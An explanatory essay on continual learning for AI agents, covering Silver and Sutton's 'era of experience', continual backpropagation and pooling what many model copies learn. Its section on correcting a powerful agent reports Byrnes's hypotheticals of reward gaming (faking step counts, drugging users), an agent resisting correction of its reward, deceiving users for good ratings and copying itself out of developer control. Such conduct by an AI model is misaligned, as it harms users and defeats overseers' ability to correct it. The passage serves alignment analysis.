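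The more of a model's weights a method changes for each user, the less of the model users can share. Titans updates only its memory network, so users could still share the rest. Hope can change almost all of its weights during a session, and sleep changes the main weights and adds new ones, so with either method each user would soon have a separate model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* therefore expects weight-based learning to appear first where many people can share one update, such as a model that learns the week's news, or in companies big enough to pay for their own copy.

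A company may be able to afford its own copy of a model. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, nine chips running all year cost about $197,000, close to the essay's figure of $200,000 or more for a senior engineer's pay. A firm with hundreds of employees and agents could spread that cost over all of them and keep the chips reasonably busy, but a freelancer could not. Patel concludes that the economics of personal weights strongly favour big organisations. An update that everyone shares, like Cursor's, costs no more to run than the model it replaces, although merging what many users teach a model is harder than keeping their lessons apart.

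## Agents that learn from a lifelong stream of experience

Most of the methods above add some learning to a language model already trained on human writing. David Silver and Richard Sutton want agents to learn mostly from experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a book chapter they released in April 2025, they predict that agents will become superhuman mainly by acting in the world and learning from what happens. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. Silver, his former doctoral student, led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind and helped build AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players.

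### The limits of human data

Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people can make an AI competent at many tasks, but they doubt that imitation alone can make it superhuman in fields such as mathematics, coding and science. Developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the high-quality human data that could improve a strong model. Human data also can't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. Synthetic data from a fixed procedure would not help for long, because the model would outgrow it. They argue that experience stays useful because it changes as the agent improves.

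The main example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with software that checks proofs.

Results in mathematics have supported this part of the argument. Systems that began as language models and then practised on checkable problems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had not proved. But developers already use this kind of practice before release to train models that do not learn afterwards. The results are therefore good evidence for learning by trial and error, but much weaker evidence that an agent has to keep learning while it works.

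### Streams, actions, rewards and plans

Silver and Sutton's agents would differ from the chatbots of early 2025 in four ways. One is that each agent would have a single stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas a chatbot mostly treats each conversation separately and aims for a good result within it. An agent with a long stream could accept a worse result this week to get a better one next year.

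Besides conversing, the agents would run code, call other programs, operate a computer through its screen as people do, read environmental sensors, and control a telescope or a robotic arm in a laboratory.

These agents' rewards would be grounded, meaning they come from the consequences of an action. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it is predicting how the cake will turn out, but if someone bakes the cake and reports how it tasted, the reward is grounded, even though it still comes from a person. Silver and Sutton think that ratings given in advance limit what an agent can learn, because it will never earn a reward for a strategy that the rater doesn't appreciate.

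Finally, the agents would plan with a world model, which predicts the results of their actions. Silver and Sutton worry that an AI that only imitates human reasoning will inherit human mistakes. An AI trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these ways of thinking by testing their ideas against the world.

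A long stream creates a difficulty, because the reward may come years after the action that earned it. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton explained how temporal difference learning, a method he helped invent, deals with this. The agent learns a value function V, which predicts how much reward will follow from a situation s. After each step, it calculates

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

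Here r is any reward received on that step, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If δ is positive, things are going better than predicted, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. For example, a chess program might get a reward of 1 for winning and nothing before that. If capturing a bishop raises its predicted chance of winning from 50% to 60%, with γ = 1 it gets δ = 0.1 long before the game ends. Sutton thinks the same process rewards a company founder for progress towards a sale ten years away.

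An invoice agent could use this method to learn on the day it sends a bill, weeks before the client pays. But its predictions have to be good first, which requires following many bills through to payment.

### A health agent and its user

One of Silver and Sutton's examples is a health assistant that follows a user for many months through wearable devices. They propose that a neural network should compute its reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. For someone who asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. They give no formula, but a simple version would be

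$$r = w_h h + w_s s + w_a a$$

where h is the fall in resting heart rate in tens of beats per minute, s is nightly sleep as a fraction of eight hours, and a is daily steps in tens of thousands. The invented numbers below compare two kinds of advice. At first the weights are w_h = 0.4, w_s = 0.2 and w_a = 0.4.

| | Late-night runs | Daytime walks |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in resting heart rate | 2 beats (h = 0.2) | 2 beats (h = 0.2) |
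| Sleep | 6 hours (s = 0.75) | 8 hours (s = 1.0) |
| Daily steps | 14,000 (a = 1.4) | 8,000 (a = 0.8) |
| Reward with first weights | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| User's satisfaction | 3 out of 10 | 8 out of 10 |
| Reward with corrected weights | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The agent tries recommending both late-night runs and daytime walks, and learns to favor the runs because they earn more reward. The user reports being exhausted. A slower learning process then adjusts the reward's weights, for example to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, until the reward agrees with the user's ratings. Daytime walks now score higher, so the agent recommends them instead. Before suggesting anything new, such as a local gym or a health podcast, the agent can use its world model to predict how the user's heart rate and sleep would respond.

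Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. If π_w is the behaviour that earns the most reward under weights w, and F is the user's feedback on that behaviour, the two levels are

$$\max_w F(\pi_w), \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_w(t)\Big]$$

The inner level can learn from thousands of sensor readings while the outer level needs only an occasional rating, so a little human data could direct a lot of independent learning. The health agent could find out which advice works without anyone knowing the answer beforehand, unlike an invoice agent with a notes file, which has to be told what the client wants.

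### Why Sutton would not start from a language model

In their chapter, Silver and Sutton allow a role for language models. They write that existing technology, with the right algorithms, is already a good enough foundation. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, AlphaProof combined a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero's learning method.

Sutton was less accommodating in his interview with Patel, who suggested that pre-training gives an agent reasonable first guesses that experience can then improve. Sutton replied that a guess must be about something that can prove it right or wrong. He thinks a language model learns what a person would say, which differs from learning what will happen when it acts. In his view, pre-training gives the model no goal in the world, so ordinary use offers nothing to correct it, and an unexpected reply from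 a user does not change it.

Patel argued that language models must be able to pursue the goal of solving a problem, since they had won gold at the mathematical olympiad. Sutton considered mathematics a special case because it means working out the consequences of assumptions, much like planning, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned by observation.

Sutton's criticisms fit a frozen model that has only been through pre-training, but they fit the methods in the previous section less well. CLaaS gives a language model a goal and updates it with scores from its work, and the memory in Titans changes most when a token is surprising. Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but he objected that it has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that this is because researchers become attached to the knowledge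 they built in and lose to methods that scale better.

The strongest evidence for this view is AlphaZero, which improved on AlphaGo by learning only from its own games. But AlphaZero had a perfect simulator of Go and could start by playing millions of bad games. An office agent can't make millions of mistakes with real clients while it learns. Even AlphaProof, which had a perfect way to check its proofs, started from human proofs.

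Sutton and Patel also disagree about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of Arctic seal hunting, which takes so many steps that no one could work it out alone, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton agreed but considered culture a small addition to trial and error. He said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. His position is hard to defend for office work, since an accountant does not discover tax law by trial and error but learns most of it from other people's writing.

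### The big world hypothesis

Sutton also makes an argument that applies whatever an agent starts from. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, argue that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and has to keep updating that approximation. They call this the big world hypothesis. Sutton told Patel that people become useful at work because they encounter their own part of the world, with its particular clients and colleagues, which nobody could have taught them in advance.

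A toy example shows why a small learner benefits from constant updating. Suppose an agent can store only one number, its guess of how many days a client takes to pay. It handles ten invoices for a client who takes 10 days, then ten for a client who takes 50, and keeps alternating. Any fixed guess between 10 and 50 is wrong by 20 days on average. An agent that moves its guess halfway towards each new result is wrong by 40 days on the first invoice after a switch, then by 20, 10, 5 and so on, which averages about 8. The agent does better by tracking the current client, even though neither client's behaviour ever changes.

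A bigger agent could store both clients' habits and wouldn't need to track. The hypothesis therefore depends on how much local detail there is compared with what a model can hold, and models keep growing. It also doesn't imply that updates must go into the weights, since a notes file can record how long a client takes to pay. Sutton would put them in the weights, and expects an agent to learn from everything it observes, of which reward is only a small part.

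### Continual backpropagation

An agent that updates its weights for years must not lose the ability to learn. The algorithm that kept learning in Dohare and colleagues' experiments, described in the first section, was continual backpropagation, and Sutton was one of its developers. It keeps a running score of how useful each unit in the network is:

$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\, u_i + (1-\eta)\, |h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

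h_i is the unit's output, the w_ik are the weights on its outgoing connections, and η is a number just below 1. A unit scores low if it is usually silent or if the rest of the network hardly uses it. Every so often the algorithm takes one of the lowest-scoring units, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the fresh unit does not disturb the network at first. New units are exempt from replacement for a while, which gives them time to become useful. The network thus always has some units as adaptable as those it started with.

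Sutton now says that the ideas behind the algorithm make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Dohare and colleagues' picture and ant experiments don't show this, because they tested the networks only on the current problem and not on earlier ones.

The usefulness score could even make forgetting worse. A unit that matters only for year-end accounts might be inactive in March. With η = 0.99, a unit that stays inactive for 1,000 updates keeps less than 0.01% of its score, so the algorithm could recycle it before December. Preventing this would require a way to distinguish useless units from those that are needed only occasionally.

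Learning directly from a stream is also unstable. Deep reinforcement learning systems normally store past experience and train on it in batches, as CLaaS does. Neural networks that train on each observation once and then discard it often fail to learn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Experience Replay, Target Networks, or Batch Updates* calls this problem the "stream barrier" and proposes a family of algorithms to overcome it.

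### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

In 2026, Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab in Toronto. They want to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. An Nvidia H100 chip holds about 80 billion one-byte weights and draws up to 700 watts, so holding a trillion weights would take 13 chips drawing up to 9,100 watts, about 450 times the target. Those chips could serve many users at once, but the estimate does not account for learning.

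The lab is named after a design that Sutton outlined in a talk at NeurIPS 2025. According to NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, every part of the agent would learn continually, and each weight would have its own learned step size. The Hope model described earlier, by contrast, sets an update schedule for each block of weights.

The agent would also build its own abstractions in five steps. An invoice agent might come to recognise when a client has stopped replying (a feature), set itself the task of getting a reply, and learn a routine for that task, such as sending a reminder and then phoning. It would then learn how long the routine takes and how often it works, and plan with the whole routine as a single action. The talk presented Oak as a vision that many separate lines of research contribute to, so there is more evidence for its parts than for the whole.

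Sutton called current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. He had told Patel that modern deep learning has no automated method for making a network apply what it learns in one situation sensibly to another. These views are hard to reconcile with the 2025 chapter, which described the existing foundation as powerful enough and the era of experience as imminent. If Sutton is right about deep learning, the kind of agent he wants to build could be a long way off.

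Silver took a different route, leaving Google DeepMind in January 2026 to start Ineffable Intelligence (Fortune, 2026). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, investors Huang and Lin write that the company is building a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs. It will use no pre-training or imitation, a more radical approach than the chapter required.

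The superlearner is meant to learn in "a world built to teach it", which suggests a simulator, where practice would be fast and cheap. But Sutton and Javed think any simulator is far simpler than the world, and they call synthetic data "a big mistake". According to the chapter, earlier reinforcement learning agents never moved from simulation, with its precisely defined rewards, to open-ended problems in reality, and Silver's company now has to achieve this.

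### Experience where success is hard to check

Silver and Sutton list many successes of reinforcement learning, including backgammon, chess, poker, StarCraft, a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube, and the cooling of Google's data centres. Cooling is the most useful for judging their forecast, because it is a commercial task in a real building. But energy use is easy to measure, and the effect of a change shows up quickly. According to The Decoder's article on the chapter, reinforcement learning's main difficulty is problems without a clear right answer, and the reasoning models of early 2025 were much better than older ones at mathematics but not necessarily at creative tasks.

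Real life is also slow. AlphaProof generated a hundred million proofs, while a health agent sees one day of its user's life per day. Suppose that one kind of advice lowers resting heart rate by δ = 1 beat per minute more than another, and that daily readings vary with a standard deviation of σ = 3 beats. If the readings are independent, detecting the difference with the usual statistical standards (95% confidence and an 80% chance of finding a real effect) takes about

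$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 141$$

days on each kind of advice. The agent would need more than nine months to settle one question, and by then the user might have changed jobs or moved house. An agent that already knew the medical literature could skip most such questions.

So far, learning from experience has worked better than learning from human data on tasks where an agent can easily make many attempts and a program can judge them. For other tasks, there is better evidence for adding experience to human data, as Cursor did when it used feedback from users to improve a pre-trained model's suggestions. The chapter's claim that experience will eventually far exceed human data could be true of the amount of data even if most of an agent's useful knowledge about an office comes from people.

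### Whether users could correct a powerful agent

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their agents would bring new risks. An agent that pursues long-term goals on its own gives people fewer chances to step in, and one that moves away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They also claim three safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware breaks or society changes, and can notice when it is upsetting people. Users can gradually correct a bad reward function, such as one that would lead an agent to use up the Earth's resources making paperclips. Real-world experiments take time, which may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

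The time limit is real for drug trials. It is much weaker for AI research, where most experiments run on computers.

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably be a reinforcement learning agent of this kind and will not centre on language models. But he thinks the proposed way of steering it would produce an agent that cooperates only while cooperation serves its goals.

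He begins with ways the agent could earn the fitness reward without making anyone fitter. It could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. If the tracker then registered 100,000 steps a day, the steps alone would earn 4.0 with the first weights above, five times as much as the late-night runs. The agent could also drug the user to raise the sleep score, or force the user to exercise forever. An agent rewarded for a Spanish exam result could bribe the examiner.

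Silver and Sutton would answer that when the user complains, the reward function changes. Byrnes accepts that this works for weak agents and expects developers to keep fixing bad behaviour this way for some time, but he argues that it fails once an agent can plan around the fix. In the health example, the first set of weights gives late-night runs a value of 0.79 and daytime walks 0.60, so by those weights a correction would reduce the agent's reward by 0.19 for each period it would have spent on the old advice. If the agent plans by its current weights, it has a reason to stop the user from complaining.

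The chapter suggests in a footnote that designers could treat the user's feedback as the agent's overall objective. The agent would then have no reason to preserve the old weights, but it would gain from anything that produces good ratings, including pressuring or deceiving the user. Byrnes compares choosing among such reward functions to choosing a spot in a snake pit, because a sophisticated method for choosing doesn't help if every option leads to dangerous behaviour.

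His other worry is that agents choose plans by their learned value function rather than directly by reward, and the two can differ in new situations. For example, many people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although their brains would reward them for taking it. Learning from the outcome normally corrects such a mismatch, but the correction comes too late if the agent's plan was to copy itself out of its developer's control.

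Byrnes considers language models less dangerous in this respect because they pick up much of their behaviour, including ordinary kindness, from human writing. Agents that learn only from reward would not. He guesses that some reward function would make such an agent care about people, but says nobody knows what it is. Rewarding the agent only for results within the next hour would reduce its motive to seize control, but would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

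A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that companies may have to solve reward gaming anyway, because agents that cheat are not very useful. Byrnes replied that companies can train today's models out of obvious lying and cheating with ordinary feedback, but that he doesn't expect this to solve the problem for agents that rely far more heavily on reinforcement learning.

*Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), a follow-up, adds that reward functions are written in code, not natural language. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the code could call a language model that has read the user's request and knows that a paint shaker isn't exercise. But using a language model brings human data back into the design, and a capable agent might learn to fool the model.

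Byrnes's examples are a fair test of the chapter's ambition, which is superhuman agents that pursue goals for years with little supervision, though they are far-fetched for a fitness app that can only read a wristband and send messages. Silver and Sutton say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment, and Silver said on a DeepMind podcast that he did not claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained. Neither has explained how a user would correct an agent that could anticipate the correction.

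Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered him there. In other public remarks, Sutton has mostly questioned the motives behind safety concerns. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he attributed part of the public's fear of AI to politics and recommended "decentralized cooperation". According to NUS News, he said many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control. Cooperation among many independent agents might keep any one of them from gaining too much power, but a designer would still have to work out what to reward the health agent for.

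## Many copies that pool what they learn

An agent that learned one client's invoices as well as an experienced clerk would be worth about as much as that clerk. Patel expects far more, because a company can run copies of one model in thousands of workplaces at once. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that the copies could "amalgamate their learnings", so that a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion usually means that AI systems design smarter successors, which then design even smarter ones. Patel's version needs no further advance in algorithms once a model can learn on the job as people do. Wide use alone would make the model more capable, and he thought it might "functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly".

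Patel had imagined a company run this way five months earlier, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*. Its workers and managers are all AIs. The central one is "mega-Sundar", named after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The real Pichai knows his company through filtered reports and a few key meetings. Mega-Sundar would send specialised copies of itself to every team and reabsorb what they learned, much as Tesla's driving software learns from millions of drivers' data. Human firms can't do this because nobody can copy knowledge out of a brain, so each new employee spends years learning what colleagues already know. Patel gave the essay a 25% chance of being roughly right about how such firms would work.

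He borrowed part of the argument from Henrich, the anthropologist he also cited on seal hunting. Henrich thinks a society's inventiveness depends on how many minds it has and how freely information passes between them. Millions of copies would do well on both counts. But copies of one model share the same weights, so they share many of the same blind spots, and a million of them would probably try a narrower range of ideas than a million people.

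Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, suggested a looser arrangement to Patel, who described it in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Agents would do jobs and bring what they learn back to a "hive mind model", which would absorb the lessons in batches through distillation, in which one model trains to behave like another. The agents could be small and specialised, with general reasoning ability and whatever else their jobs require. The copies wouldn't need to be in constant contact, and a company could run the batches every night or every month, but it would still need some way to merge the lessons.

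### Pooling notes

The simplest way for copies to pool what they learn is a shared store of notes. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) proposes one in which any agent can deposit records of its work and any other can retrieve them. In an experiment in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents shared their successful attempts and the rules they drew from them, and reached a success rate of 0.62 after answering 50 questions each. A lone agent needed 500 questions to reach the same rate. The group therefore learned ten times as fast, which is the most ten agents could gain by pooling, but they were all working on the same benchmark.

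Real users want different things. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system called ShareMem that separates procedures from preferences. Agents share the procedures after a language model has replaced details such as names with general descriptions. Preferences stay with the user they came from. For example, a shared coding procedure might include a step to check the naming convention, which each agent then looks up for its own user. The table shows average scores for one of the four models they tested, Qwen 3.6-27B.

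| Task | No memory | Own lessons and preferences | Everyone's lessons and preferences | Everyone's lessons, own preferences (ShareMem) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating websites (% of steps) | 36.9 | 43.1 | – | 47.2 |
| Personal errands such as deliveries and travel (% of tasks) | 7.0 | 26.9 | 25.9 | 29.1 |
| Coding to one user's rules (out of 100) | 2.6 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 69.3 |

With all four models, ShareMem beat an agent's own memory on these measures, by between 0.2 and 4.1 points. Pooling everything was riskier. When Gemma 4 could also see other users' preferences, its coding score fell from 56.2 to 50.1, even though the software labelled those preferences as someone else's. The website test has no personal preferences, so it has no score for pooling everyone's. Sharing helped most where an agent had little relevant experience of its own. The website test exaggerates this benefit, because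 Hu and colleagues removed each user's own experience of the site being tested.

Other shared memories have produced gains of a similar size. *EpiCon* (2026) reports that a shared bank of lessons raised average scores on eleven benchmarks by 1.7 to 4.9 points compared with no memory. *MemCo* (2026) points out that how useful a shared lesson is depends on the receiving agent's environment.

These results expose a tension in Patel's case. He thinks on-the-job learning matters because so much of what makes an employee good is local. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he wrote that such knowledge "simply can't be stuffed into a shared training run". But the more local a lesson is, the less it helps copies that work elsewhere. In the errands test, an agent's memory of its own user added 20 points, while everyone else's lessons added two. Pooling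 is useful for skills that workplaces of the same kind share. Those skills may be most of what a tax accountant learns on the job but only a little of what Patel's editors learn.

### Training one model on everyone's sessions

Copies could also share more than notes. While a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in its context, and Patel suggested in the essay on automated firms that copies might pass these directly to one another. But they take up a lot of space. Patel later calculated that Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, stores 320 kilobytes for every token in its context, about 35 million times as much as its weights retain per token of training data. A million-token session would take up 320 gigabytes, and one session from each of 100,000 copies would total 32 petabytes. No model could work with all of that at once, so it has to be compressed,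 which training does.

Patel thinks AI companies waste their best training data. They use 30–50% of their computing power to serve users, and none of that work improves the model. He compared the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship.

Training the model on raw transcripts of its own sessions teaches it little, because they contain what it was already likely to write, and repeated rounds can make it more confident in its mistakes. It needs outside evidence of which work was good or bad, such as a correction, a passed test or a paid invoice. Patel's essay on firms cites a related argument from the writer Gwern Branwen, that a company's internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which profit and loss provide. A pool of copies needs such a measure even more, because a false lesson about tax law in the shared weights would reach every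 client at the next update, while one employee's false belief would harm only that employee's clients.

Patel favours self-distillation, the technique that worked best in the CLaaS experiment. In his example, a user works with an agent for a week and then gives it a thumbs up. The company then distils that week into the shared model, which learns from the session without memorising the transcript.

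Products in use so far have learned only one thing from all their users. Cursor's edit-prediction model, Patel's example, handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from each one which edits programmers accept. Invoices are harder because clients' preferences differ. If 70% of clients want a logo and 30% don't, and the model can't tell them apart, the best it can do is include the logo and disappoint 30% of them. Naming each client in the training data would solve this but compromise privacy.

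Confidentiality could prevent copies from sharing some of the most useful lessons. A consultant's agent might discover why a negotiation with a supplier failed, and the client would not want a competitor's agent to know the reason. Human consultants also take know-how from one client to the next, but they do it one person at a time, and they can judge what would break a confidence. ShareMem replaces names with general descriptions, which reduces the risk, but someone might still work out where a lesson came from.

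Pooling makes forgetting easier to manage, because a batch drawn from many copies would include invoices, French and programming together, and each update would have to work for all of them. Old examples would still have to be mixed in to preserve skills that nobody used that month.

### Adding up weight changes

Alternatively, each copy could train its own adapter and the company could combine the adapters afterwards. This avoids collecting transcripts in one place. If θ_0 is the shared model and Δ_t is the change that adapter t makes to it, the merged model is

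$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t$$

where λ sets how strongly to apply the changes. With λ = 1 the company simply adds them up. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, tried this on an open model with 8 billion weights and four public adapters, for mathematics, code, general language and medicine.

| | School maths problems (%) | Short programs (%) | Harder maths (%) |
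|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.7 | 62.8 | 15.4 |
| Four adapters at full strength | 60.3 | 44.5 | 14.2 |
| Four adapters at half strength | 70.5 | 56.1 | 17.0 |

Adding the changes at full strength seriously damaged the model. At half strength, it kept its school maths ability but wrote worse code than before, even though one of the adapters was for code. Its gain on harder maths was about the size of the statistical error. The adapters were part of the problem. Most of them helped little even when Aharon and colleagues applied them one at a time, so there was little improvement for a merger to preserve.

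Checking the quality of the adapters mattered as much as the arithmetic used to combine them. Adding one adapter trained for a slightly different version of the model roughly doubled the loss on school maths. In a random sample of 80 public adapters, only 7.5% passed a check that they matched their stated model and changed it by more than a trivial amount. A company that pools its own copies could avoid such mismatches until it released a new model. Every stored adapter would then stop fitting, though written lessons would still be usable.

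The changes interfere because different tasks push the same weights in opposite directions, as *Frequency-Aware Continual Learning for Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection with Large Language Models* (2026) explains. To avoid this, *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) proposes letting a new skill use what earlier adapters stored without changing it.

Protecting every old skill uses up space, though. The adapter in the earlier example had 64 columns and changed a table with 4,096. To avoid overlap, each adapter needs 64 directions of its own, so the table has room for only 64 adapters. A company with 100,000 adapters would have to let them overlap, or find the parts they have in common and store those once. The second option amounts to training a single model on all the lessons, which leads back to distillation.

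### How much the copies could learn

Suppose some method of merging works perfectly. How fast the shared model would learn depends on how many copies there are and how well each one learns. Let N be the number of copies, h the hours each works per day, and E the number of hours a copy needs to learn what a person learns in one. With 2,000 hours in a working year, the pool gains each day

$$G = \frac{N h}{2000\,E}$$

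working years of human-equivalent learning. Take 100,000 copies that work 24 hours a day and learn 1,000 times less per hour than a person. They put in 2.4 million hours a day, which are worth 2,400 human hours, or 1.2 working years. In a calendar year they would gain about 438.

The result is very sensitive to E. Patel has called models a millionth as sample-efficient as people, but that figure is per token, and a model processes more tokens per hour than a person does. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 2,700 tokens. An agent that processes 50 tokens a second processes 180,000 an hour, about 67 times as many. A million-fold disadvantage per token is therefore about a 15,000-fold disadvantage per hour.

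| Hours a copy needs to match one human hour | Pool's gain per day | Pool's gain per calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,400 human hours | 438 working years |
| 15,000 | 160 human hours | 29 working years |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 human hours | 0.4 working years |

Under the most pessimistic assumption, 100,000 copies working around the clock would together learn less than one full-time employee does. Under the most optimistic, they would gain more than 400 years of experience each year across all their jobs. Spread over 1,000 occupations, that is about five months in each, while a person working in one of them would gain a full year. The shared model would still have broader experience than any person.

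More copies would change that. At E = 1,000, about 228 copies working around the clock would learn as much as one full-time employee. To gain ten years of experience per year in each of 1,000 occupations, a company would need about 2.3 million copies. Patel imagines billions, but a leading AI company might have enough users to run 2.3 million, so E is a bigger obstacle than the number of copies.

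Adding more copies won't speed up some lessons. A day's gain of 1.2 working years comes from 100,000 copies each working a single day, so no copy has waited six weeks to see whether a client paid. The copies can learn from many invoices at once, but only after those six weeks.

Pooling is most useful when results come quickly and the question is the same for everyone. The health agent in the previous section needed 282 daily readings, collected over more than nine months, to find out which of two kinds of advice lowers one user's heart rate more. Together, 282 users could collect as many useful readings in a day if the effect showed up at once and the users were similar enough to compare. But the pooled readings would show which advice works better on average, and that may not be the better advice for a particular user.

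### What another copy adds

These figures are based on the assumption that no two copies learn the same thing, which Patel doubts. He wrote that each of the first 1,000 consultant agents would learn a lot, and that each of the next 1,000 would learn less. He asked whether consulting has so many rare situations that the millionth agent would see something important that the other 999,999 had missed.

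If a situation comes up in a fraction p of jobs, the chance that at least one of N jobs includes it is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

| Copies, doing one job each | Situation in 1 job of 10,000 | Situation in 1 job of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

If each copy did one job, a thousand copies would probably miss a situation that comes up once in 10,000 jobs, while a hundred thousand would almost certainly find it. More copies than that would help only with rarer situations. But if 100,000 copies each did 20 short jobs a day, they would complete a million in half a day, and within a week or so most of the situations they met would be ones that some copy had already seen.

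How much the remaining rare cases matter depends on the work. A consultant loses very little by never having seen a one-in-a-million client problem, but a pharmacist who has never seen a one-in-a-million drug interaction might kill someone. Self-driving cars are hard to perfect largely because of rare events. Consulting is therefore a favorable example for Patel's argument.

Meeting a situation once is enough only for a fast learner. If the model needs 1,000 examples where a person needs one, it has to complete about 10 million jobs to learn the one-in-10,000 case, which takes the same 100,000 copies five days. The one-in-a-million case takes a billion jobs, or 500 days. Low sample efficiency therefore means that each copy contributes less, but also that extra copies remain useful for longer, because the pool needs repeats that a better learner would find redundant. Written notes partly avoid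 this problem, since an agent can record a lesson after a single encounter if the lesson can be put into words.

Patel suspects that total learning grows as N^b, where N is the number of copies and b is below 1. He gives no value for b. If it were 0.3, a million copies would learn about 8 times as much as 1,000 copies. That would still be valuable, but it would look like steady improvement rather than an explosion. He also expects continual learning to arrive in stages, as in-context learning did, with rivals copying each step. This is another reason he doubts that the first company to succeed would pull far ahead.

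### The computation it would take

Greenblatt's comparison between brains and training runs, described in the second section, gives a different kind of limit. In June 2025, he expected training runs to reach 10^27 operations soon, or about 3,300 human lifetimes at 3 × 10^23 operations each. A model that learned as efficiently as the best people would get thousands of lifetimes of learning from one such run.

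In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of how well its models predict text after pre-training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and he credited fast progress in algorithms. backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

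For most Claude models, the budget is under 333 lifetimes, a tenth of what Greenblatt expected. His argument still holds, because a person with 300 lifetimes of study would far surpass any human expert. But the gap in efficiency between models and people is smaller than it looked, and better algorithms have been narrowing it without on-the-job learning.

The same numbers give an estimate of how much computation pooling might take. In a year, 100,000 copies accumulate about 3 × 10^12 seconds of experience. If a human lifetime of 3 × 10^23 operations covers between 30 and 80 years, a brain uses roughly 1 to 3 × 10^14 operations a second. Processing all the copies' experience at that rate would take between 4 × 10^26 and 10^27 operations a year, four to ten times the total training computation of most Claude models. A large company could probably afford it, but 2.3 million copies would need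 about 23 times as much. Greenblatt similarly wrote that Patel's rapid superintelligence might come less rapidly if efficient learning turned out to need a great deal of computation. Discarding routine sessions would reduce the computation and lose little, since most sessions repeat what is already in the pool.

### A collective that chooses what to learn

The calculations above treat the copies as passive, learning from whatever work arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, asked readers to consider the whole group of AIs inside a company as the learner. The group could read records of failed jobs, talk to customers and notice that agents lack some skill. It could then put the equivalent of thousands of engineers to work building practice environments for that skill, train on those environments and update the models. It might need 1,000 times as much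 data as a person, but with tens of thousands of copies collecting well-chosen data, it would learn new jobs faster than people do.

This is a good answer to part of Patel's argument. At the rates above, a pool of copies would take 500 days to meet a one-in-a-million situation 1,000 times by chance. A collective that hears about it once could write 1,000 practice versions that afternoon. This kind of training already makes models more capable even when their pre-training has not improved. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. People chose what those models practised, whereas in Kokotajlo's proposal AIs would choose.

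This argument doesn't address the point about local knowledge. Choosing targets well doesn't reduce the work of building an environment for one laboratory's slides. AI might reduce that work greatly, since Kokotajlo's engineers are AIs.

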